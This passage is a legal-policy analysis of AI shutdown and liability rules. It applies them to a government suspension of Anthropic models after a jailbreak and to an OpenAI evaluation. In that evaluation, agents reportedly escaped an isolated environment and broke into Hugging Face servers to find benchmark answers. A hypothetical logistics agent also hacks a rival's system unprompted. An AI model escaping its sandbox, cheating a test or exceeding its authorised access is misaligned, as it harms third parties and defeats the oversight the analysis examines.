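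The order did not require a full shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it had to restrict all users rather than only some. A company can carry out a graduated order only if it has already built the means to do so.

Access came back in stages:

- 14 to 16 June: senior Anthropic technical staff met officials in Washington, and the talks ended without agreement.
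- 26 June: Lutnick sent a second letter. It let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes. Fable 5 stayed off.
- 30 June: the department lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable 5, after about 18 days.

#### What the jailbreak showed

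David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lutnick's letter gave another reason for the controls, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

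Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), concedes that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

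Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it chose the outside expert who backed it, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, the jailbreak justified an emergency only if it unlocked abilities that weaker models lacked, and the public evidence suggests it did not.

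Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter during the shutdown, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more innocent requests. The government can fairly point out that this fix came only after the order. Anthropic could probably have built it while still selling Fable 5, though perhaps with less urgency.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip firms about particular Chinese customers. It had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

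Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, because the order also covered Canadians and the French.

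Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, but a customer who uses Fable 5 receives answers and never sees the weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under the controls, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

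The department's best answer is that a rival could obtain some of the technology by distilling the model from its outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules let companies release compiled software to foreigners in the United States even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible. It found the case strongest for controlling the weights themselves, but that would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers and hardly any customers.

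No court settled the question, so the department could try the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software firm with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

#### No published test and no hearing

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what standard he had applied. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic was given a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen before the department lifted the order. One signatory, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

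Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered some of this at a July hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and, in substance, not on a phone call. He also said that letters of this kind do not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive. He did not describe a threshold. When the controls ended, Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer could not use that explanation to test its own model.

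Anthropic could negotiate or sue, but it had no hearing before the order and no set procedure for appealing it. Even the AI Kill Switch Act's limited procedure, with an answer due within five days and a named appeals court, would have given it more protection.

Customers had no notice either. Anthropic's older models kept running, so most customers had an alternative, but Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival. Security teams lost a tool for repairing software. Krikorian says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with an earlier version of Mythos.

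### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a difficult benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. It reduced their usual safeguards to find the limit of their abilities and ran them in an isolated environment (OpenAI 2026). Agents built on these models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies share AI models and data, to find the benchmark's answers. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already announced, played a smaller part.

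OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June:

- Late May: an OpenAI team noticed that agents in training had reached the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
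- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents had overloaded an internal service. It repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing.
- 11 and 12 July: agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and gained wide control of several groups of machines.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, made it public.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs.
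- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and entered a few accounts on other services. OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. It deactivated and encrypted the research model.

OpenAI had the technical means to stop these runs throughout, but 22 days passed between the June alert and the first stop. OpenAI did not run its monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It later estimated that the version of this monitoring in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Under a rule the company has since adopted, whoever responds to one of its most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

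### Four texts applied to the two events

| Text | Anthropic's models in June | OpenAI's test in July |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No order possible, because there was no covered incident | Uncertain, because the agents were taking part in a test |
| EU Article 93 | Could apply to the EU market, if the event had come after 2 August | Could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly to the unreleased model |
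| UK amendment NC12 | No, because nobody had compromised a network | Probably not, because the risk was not clearly catastrophic |
| SB 1047 | Duty to be able to shut down, but no power to order it | The same duty, which also covered the unreleased model |

#### Testing: the first gap in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face breach when it announced the bill, but the breach did not inspire the text. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies heard of the intrusion.

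An order requires a covered incident, which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the breach may therefore not qualify.

The best argument for covering the incident is that the U.S. House of Representatives text defines red-teaming as requiring a "controlled environment". OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, so the agents had arguably left the test when they broke into them. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition, and that the agents were still working on the benchmark. A court could go either way. If the exclusion did not apply, the rest of the analysis would be easy, because agents that break into a third party to cheat on a test are pursuing a goal that their developer did not intend.

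Even a favourable reading would have left the Secretary little to do. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If it had counted from 20 July, when it found that its agents were linked to the breach, it would already have been stopping the runs. An order could still have forced it to preserve the model and its records for government inspectors. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but a company can choose not to do that.

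The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Without it, a laboratory that deliberately provoked bad behaviour in a sealed test would have to report it, and might test less. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the breach by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

#### Misuse: the second gap

The fear in June was that people would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems, and nobody alleged that it had acted on a goal of its own. The bill has no trigger for such attacks until serious harm has followed. The government's best argument would rest on one of the bill's examples of loss of control, in which a system behaves "contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a high-stakes context. Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to refuse certain requests, and after the jailbreak it complied with some of them. But the definition that the example illustrates requires the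 system to pursue an unintended goal, and a jailbroken model is normally pursuing its user's goal.

Amazon's researchers were also testing the model. The definition of red-teaming does not require the developer to run the test, so outside researchers looking for flaws would probably fall within the exclusion too. If so, the Secretary could not have acted on their finding, however alarming it was.

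On these facts, the bill would neither have authorised nor prevented the June order. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, because the bill does not make its own procedure the only way to shut down a model.

#### Last year's income: the third gap

A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, neither event qualifies, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, and OpenAI's research model was never for sale.

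On a broader reading, once a company qualifies through an older model, the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing. OpenAI's research model could then be covered even though it was never for sale. Broadband Breakfast takes the narrower view that covered systems are those offered to third parties, but the bill puts that condition in the definition of the company. The broader reading makes more sense of the bill, though a developer with no earlier product would still escape the duty. Counting a company's total revenue, as California and New York do, would remove the dispute about established firms. Covering newcomers would require a compute test with no revenue condition.

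#### Article 93

If the Amazon report had appeared in September instead of June, the Commission could have used Article 93 against Fable 5, assuming that the model's training passed 10^25 operations. A request to reduce the risk requires an evaluation by the Commission, so a rival company's report would not have been enough. The Commission could have demanded a withdrawal without an evaluation, but a court would ask why withdrawal was proportionate if weaker models could do the same thing.

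The more likely course is a structured dialogue that ends in binding commitments, much like Anthropic's eventual settlement with Washington. Anthropic improved the filter, and promised to give government testers early access and to warn promptly about serious jailbreaks. In Europe, this could have happened while the model stayed on sale.

In response to the July breach, the Commission could have asked OpenAI to reduce risks from GPT-5.6 Sol if EU customers were using it. Restricting or withdrawing the research model would have had little effect, since it was never on the market. The Commission also could not have used Article 93 to directly stop an evaluation in an American data centre.

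#### NC12

The British clause let a minister act only after an AI system had helped to compromise a network, and in June none had. A minister would have had to wait until someone used the jailbreak successfully.

In July an AI system plainly compromised a network, but it is uncertain whether Hugging Face's network would have counted as a relevant one. The agents were looking for benchmark answers and did not threaten essential services, so the minister would have struggled to show the catastrophic risk that the clause also required. The clause worked through data centres, so if OpenAI's test ran outside Britain and some of Hugging Face's servers were inside it, the minister could have reached only the victim's machines.

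#### SB 1047

SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown, so it would not have produced the June order. It would have required Anthropic to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, if the underlying model met the bill's compute and cost thresholds. Anthropic withdrew both models from customers in less than five hours, which would probably have counted as prompt, but a full shutdown would also have required stopping the copies its own staff used.

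The bill fits the July breach better than the other texts do. Its duties began before training and covered every model the developer controlled, with no exception for tests and no requirement that the model be on sale. The written shutdown conditions it required might have helped the staff who received the alert on 27 June, although conditions about catastrophic harm would not necessarily have covered agents sending each other unauthorised messages. The rule OpenAI adopted afterwards is more useful to an engineer on call, because it is triggered by an alert and sets a time limit.

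### What critics and defenders drew from the June order

The order's defenders point out that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, takes this argument seriously but does not adopt it. He distinguishes between controlling models that add to what an adversary can already do and controlling any model with a sensitive ability. The first approach requires officials to know what every other model can do. The second is easier to run and lets them act earlier, but it could apply to almost every frontier model. The government restricted only Anthropic, which fits the first approach, but published no comparison with other models to justify singling it out.

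Kessler told the House that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share their models before release. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary sharing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". A statutory licence would at least have given companies written conditions, though critics of licensing usually worry about delay.

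Some critics objected mainly to the effects abroad. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on relations between the US and Europe, argues that allied governments now know that Washington can cut them off from American AI without recourse. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, making the same point about being "unplugged overnight". It also quotes critics who blame Anthropic too, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said the company was reaping what its "fear mongering" had sown.

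Anthropic itself did not object to the power, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what such a process might include. An independent agency would review a credible, acute threat within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency produced a written, independently validated finding within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak would call for repair and monitoring, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards would justify limiting access.

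Under these rules Anthropic would probably have had to patch Fable 5 and keep selling it. The main practical difficulty is staff. Rasser would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, which he says has roughly 30 employees and spends about a tenth as much as its British counterpart. A 72-hour review would also have done nothing about the Hugging Face breach before 16 July, because no outsider knew until then that there was anything to review.

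## How the provisions combine in one law and across borders

A company that receives a shutdown order will usually have already filed documents with the authorities, and may have earned some protection by doing so. A prosecutor or an injured claimant can later use the same documents against it. A legislature that adopts more than one of the three provisions needs to decide how they affect each other, but legislatures have mostly left this to the courts.

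The pending FRONTIER Act comes closest to combining all three provisions in one text. It would create a register, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, and shield auditors, but not developers, from lawsuits.

### Registration as a condition of protection

None of the laws and bills protects a developer just for registering, which is sensible because a filed form does not make a disaster less likely. Registration could still be useful as one condition among several. New York's penalty for a missing statement comes to $365,000 a year. Suppose a state also offered only registered companies a shield against the $40 million of expected damages in Harrow's example. Losing the shield by missing the deadline would then cost a company over 100 times as much as the fine. To avoid ruining a company over a clerical slip, the state could restore the shield for any harm that happens after a late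 filing.

Registration also matters to shutdown orders, but the FRONTIER Act would allow orders against developers that don't have to register. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, only "large" frontier developers would register, meaning those that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. But the Secretary could send an emergency order to any developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Linden, with its second model and its $80 million of revenue, could receive an order without ever having registered. Because the order takes effect when officials serve it, they would have to find out during the emergency who at Linden should receive it. Congress could fix this by requiring every developer that an order can reach to register.

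### Protection that depends on the switch

A legislature could offer a safe harbour only to developers that have tested their off switch. No statute does this yet. SB 1047, as introduced, instead exempted developers from the shutdown duty if they certified a planned model as harmless, but required them to stop running the model if the certificate proved wrong.

A tested shutdown switch would be a better condition than most, because an observer can record in a drill whether every copy under the developer's control stopped answering within an hour. The condition is harder to define for open-weight models. If it covers only copies that the developer controls, Linden meets it easily and gets protection for a model that nobody can recall. If it covers every copy, no developer of an open-weight model can qualify. The narrower condition seems tolerable for a safe harbour against fines but hard to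 defend for a liability shield, since people hurt by a copy outside the developer's control would lose their claim.

Protection could also lapse when a company defies an order. The FRONTIER Act has no developer safe harbour to withdraw, so it relies on penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and, for wilful defiance, up to ten years in prison. Calder, the hypothetical developer in the comparison below, has annual revenue of $2 billion, or about $5.5 million a day, so defying an order would cost it more than obeying. Harrow earns about $16 million a day and might lose less by paying a single daily fine than by obeying. The prospect of prison would probably matter more to Harrow's managers.

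The order would also bind anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. That might include a cloud company that knowingly kept a suspended model running, which would partly close the gap the AI Kill Switch Act leaves when a developer refuses to act.

Whether it is fair for a developer to lose a safe harbour for defying an order depends on how soon a court can review the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Even if it applied for a hearing on the first day, it could wait 30 days for a decision, and no court could review the order in the meantime except on constitutional claims. Calder's revenue over 30 days is about $164 million. If Calder also lost its protection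 from lawsuits by disobeying, it would have to obey even a plainly mistaken order. A fairer rule would remove the protection only for defying an order that a court had upheld or had declined to suspend.

In other respects this procedure is better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary would have to prove the case at the hearing, show the developer the evidence, and state in the order what would end it. Provisional orders would lapse after at most 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

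The two bills also conflict. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. The AI Kill Switch Act was drafted earlier, so it could not have referred to it. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, Homeland Security could probably still act on a completed incident that threatened nothing worse, but not on the most dangerous incidents.

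The same clause addresses the June order against Anthropic. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls restricting a model under old powers, with no due process for the company, a serious problem that legislation should remedy as soon as possible. Section 8 would make such an action unenforceable if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. The Commerce Department could reply that it acted for a different reason, to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, so the clause would only partly close the loophole.

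### Reports as evidence against the company

A company that reports an incident, whether to earn trust or to comply with a duty, creates a record of what it knew and when. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and quarterly risk summaries that developers send to the Commerce Department, so one honest report might bring enquiries from dozens of offices. The attorneys general could then sue over breaches of the Act's reporting duties, for up to $1 million per violation per day.

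Developers with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. Its reports, due at least every six months, would list each weakness and the recommended repair. If a developer ignored a recommendation before a disaster, the victims would have strong evidence of the recklessness that defeats the shields in SB 3444 and the RISE Act.

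The Act exempts these assessments from freedom of information requests, but that does not stop a court from ordering a developer to produce them, and nothing in the Act bars claimants from using reports as evidence. Only people seriously injured through wilful misconduct, or the representatives of people injured or killed by it, could sue the auditors, and they would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Victims would therefore sue the developer instead, using the auditor's report as evidence.

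Reports can also lead to a shutdown. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers might therefore tell auditors as little as possible, although the Act gives auditors a right of access to unredacted records and staff.

US aviation law offers a model for reducing this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, and federal law keeps its final reports out of damages suits. Claimants can still use the underlying evidence, such as flight recorder data and maintenance logs. An AI law could keep incident reports out of court while leaving the model's logs available. Victims would lose a convenient summary but could still sue, and the engineer who writes the report would have less reason to consult a lawyer about its wording.

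### Who pays when a shutdown harms customers

If Calder switches off a model that hospitals and warehouses depend on, the customers will usually bear the loss, whether or not the shutdown was justified.

Suppose a hospital pays Calder $40,000 a month, and a three-day outage costs it $600,000 in cancelled operations. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap damages, often at a year's fees, here $480,000. They also usually let the supplier suspend the service for security reasons. The hospital might recover only the $4,000 in fees it paid for those three days. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava describes companies asking suppliers for the ability to stop an AI system themselves, and advises using contracts to allocate liability.

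A government order improves Calder's position. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, excuses a seller of goods whose good-faith compliance with a government order prevents delivery, even if the order later proves invalid. American courts apply a similar principle to services. But the excuse covers only what the order required. If the European Commission told Calder to withdraw its model in the EU and Calder switched it off everywhere because that was simpler, a customer in Chicago could object that the order did not apply there. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in June, when it cut off Americans too because it could not reliably tell who was foreign.

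Liability caps in a contract do not normally bind physically injured people who never signed it, such as patients. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person might argue that software that stops abruptly with no safe fallback is defective. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. This might cover an official order to stop, but it would not help a developer that stopped voluntarily.

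The shutdown texts do little to cover customers' losses. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on them. The AI Kill Switch Act's notice to customers would help them find a substitute but would not pay for one. NC12, the British clause, would have allowed compensation for data centre operators but not for their customers. The EU's AI Act leaves customers' claims for compensation to other law.

A developer that shuts down a system voluntarily has the least legal protection, which gives it a reason to wait. If an agent were behaving strangely, Calder's lawyers might prefer to ask the regulator for a shutdown order. A legislature could remove that incentive by barring contract claims over a shutdown if the developer reasonably believed there was a danger of serious harm, reported it within 72 hours, and restored the service once the danger had passed. The reporting condition would stop companies from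 presenting a commercial withdrawal as a safety measure. Claims for physical injury should still be allowed, since otherwise developers would have little reason to build a safe fallback.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of whether businesses that depend on these models could keep operating if the models were shut down. Until legislators answer it, a hospital's best protection is to keep a second AI supplier.

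### One developer in several jurisdictions

Calder is a company in Virginia. In April 2026 it released a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which it sells worldwide, using a local partner in China. Its revenue last year was $2 billion. On 5 December 2026, an agent built on the model to book lorries breaks into a rival firm's scheduling system to free up slots. Nobody instructed it to do this. Deliveries to hospitals fail on three continents for two days, four patients suffer serious injuries, and the losses total $150 million.

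In the table, "absent" means that there is no provision of that kind specific to AI. Ordinary criminal, contract and injury law applies everywhere.

| Jurisdiction | Registration | Regulatory protection | Liability protection | Shutdown duty | Shutdown power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force: notify the Commission of the model | In force: code of practice | Absent | Absent for models; enacted for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | In force: Article 93 |
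| California | Absent | In force: a recognised federal incident rule can replace the state's | Absent; from January 2027 an audit counts as evidence | Absent | Absent |
| New York | Enacted, from January 2027 | Enacted, from January 2027: as in California | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Illinois | Absent | Enacted, from January 2027: federal rules can replace more of the state's duties | Pending but stalled: SB 3444 | Absent | Absent |
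| US federal law | Pending: FRONTIER Act | Absent | Pending: RISE Act, for professional uses only | Pending: AI Kill Switch Act | Pending: AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act |
| UK | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Pending: general cybersecurity directions |
| China | In force: filing, close to a licence | Absent | Absent | In force, for illegal content | In force |
| South Korea | Absent, but large foreign firms must name a local representative | In force for now: no fines for at least the first year | Absent | Absent | In force: order to stop a violation |

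Calder's most urgent reports are due in Europe, where the code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on severity. California allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the same incident happened a month later, New York would require a report within 72 hours and Illinois would have its own reporting duty. Calder will probably write one careful account for the shortest deadline and adapt it for the others. Calder would be wise to keep the versions consistent, because a claimant's lawyer will compare them.

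The Commission could then ask Calder to restrict the model or withdraw it in the EU, though binding commitments are more likely if Calder has signed the code and offers a repair. South Korea's ministry could order Calder to correct any breach of its duties to manage the risks of very large models. In China, the regulator could suspend the partner's service. No AI law in the three American states lets an official stop the model, although an attorney general could ask a court for an injunction under general law.

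At federal level, the two pending shutdown powers would apply differently to these facts. The incident crosses the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million of damage from unintended conduct, so Homeland Security could issue an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. One incident with four injured patients would not prove such a risk, but evidence that the agent was still breaking into other hospital suppliers might.

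None of the jurisdictions gives Calder a liability shield, so the patients can sue. A French patient would probably have to rely on the older product liability rules, since the new directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. No jurisdiction requires Calder to have a tested way to switch off a general-purpose model, so Calder would break no shutdown law if its switch failed. China's duty comes closest, but it covers content, not agents that escape control.

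### How federal preemption would redraw the table

American companies have long wanted one national rulebook for AI. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Congress has been reluctant to preempt the states, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that provided for a Justice Department task force to sue states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these measures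 is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC disputes that either the president or the commission can override state law.

The FRONTIER Act would be a statute, and its section 9 is narrower than those attempts. States could not adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reports. They would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for deployers and users, protections for children, and control of their own purchasing. According to material from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, narrowing the section from a draft released in June won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

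The word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws such as SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) makes the intention clear by naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but a court would give more weight to the bill's own words.

On 19 November Trahan proposed instead that federal law be a floor, displacing weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in force. She had published no bill text by the end of the month, so the right-hand column below is partly a forecast.

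| State rule | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety frameworks and incident reports | Displaced | Survive where more protective |
| New York's register | Probably displaced | Uncertain |
| Illinois's outside audits | Displaced | Survive if more protective |
| A state duty to have an off switch | Survives | Survives |
| Negligence and product liability | Survive | Survive |
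| A state liability shield | Probably survives | Uncertain |

The bill would displace New York's register because the bill's audit category includes any requirement to obtain "registration" that relates to catastrophic risk. Calder would instead file a similar form with the Commerce Department, every year rather than every two years, and would risk a $10,000 penalty for each day without one. A shutdown duty modelled on SB 1047 would survive because it is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. This may surprise companies that support preemption to escape such duties. A shield like SB 3444 would probably survive the bill as introduced, because a shield places no obligation on developers.

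Section 9 also has a timing problem. It has no start date of its own, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill, but the federal duties would start later. The department would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting channel, and large developers would have a year before they had to publish a framework, undergo an audit or register. In the meantime, states could not enforce their rules and most of the federal replacements would not yet apply. If Calder's lorry agent caused an incident in the second month, Calder might not owe a report to anyone in the United States. Delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal counterpart begins would solve this.

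Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. This is easy for reporting times, since the federal limit of 72 hours is stricter than California's 15 days. It is harder when one law has the shorter deadline and the other covers more kinds of incident. Judges could compare the laws clause by clause, which would leave Calder with a mixture of the strictest rules, or as a whole, which would be simpler but less predictable. Illinois's deemed-compliance clause, which lets a state agency decide which federal rules can replace the state's, might help. If every state with a frontier law had a similar clause, a floor would burden companies much less. But each agency would be judging its own state's law, and might not often find the federal rule good enough.

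The CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, is sceptical of separate state rules. At a debate on 1 December, he argued that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent duties fall hardest on small firms (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is good for AI rules in general but weaker for frontier laws, which apply to only a few large companies and share much of their wording. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

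Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the June draft's three-year freeze on state law. His objection is stronger against section 9 as introduced, which has no expiry date. His own bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Section 9 would bar most of a revived version, though not its child protection plan, while a federal floor might spare any provisions that went further than federal law.

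The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also bears on the liability column. It would stop states from penalising developers for unlawful acts that third parties commit with their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. If Congress read "penalise" to include damages, the families in the gas attack example could lose their state-law claims against Harrow, without Harrow having to publish a protocol or do anything else in return.

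Neither version of the FRONTIER Act is likely to pass before this Congress ends. Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He has not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which favours a federal minimum standard that states can exceed. But President Trump could still veto a bill that left strict state laws in place.

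### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, would leave every cell of Calder's table unchanged. The companies promised four things, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls against unintended hacking
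- an internal team that checks the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

The AI agreement between Trump and tech leaders does not create a register, protect developers from regulators or lawsuits, or commit them to being able to shut a model down. Trump described it as "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose their own verifier, but only from organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, which could revoke those licences.

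If the signatories hire their auditors in the next few months, they will be ahead of both Illinois and the pending federal bill. Illinois's SB 315 does not require audits until 2028, and even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act now, large developers would have a year to commission their first compliance audit. IANS reports that the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into laws or regulations later.

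A voluntary promise can also gain legal force indirectly. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a signatory that advertised its audits but never commissioned any. In a negligence suit, courts look at what careful companies in the industry do. Calder did not sign the Accord, but the injured patients' lawyers could point out that six of the biggest AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors, and ask why Calder had not. The Accord gives Calder no protection if it does the same.
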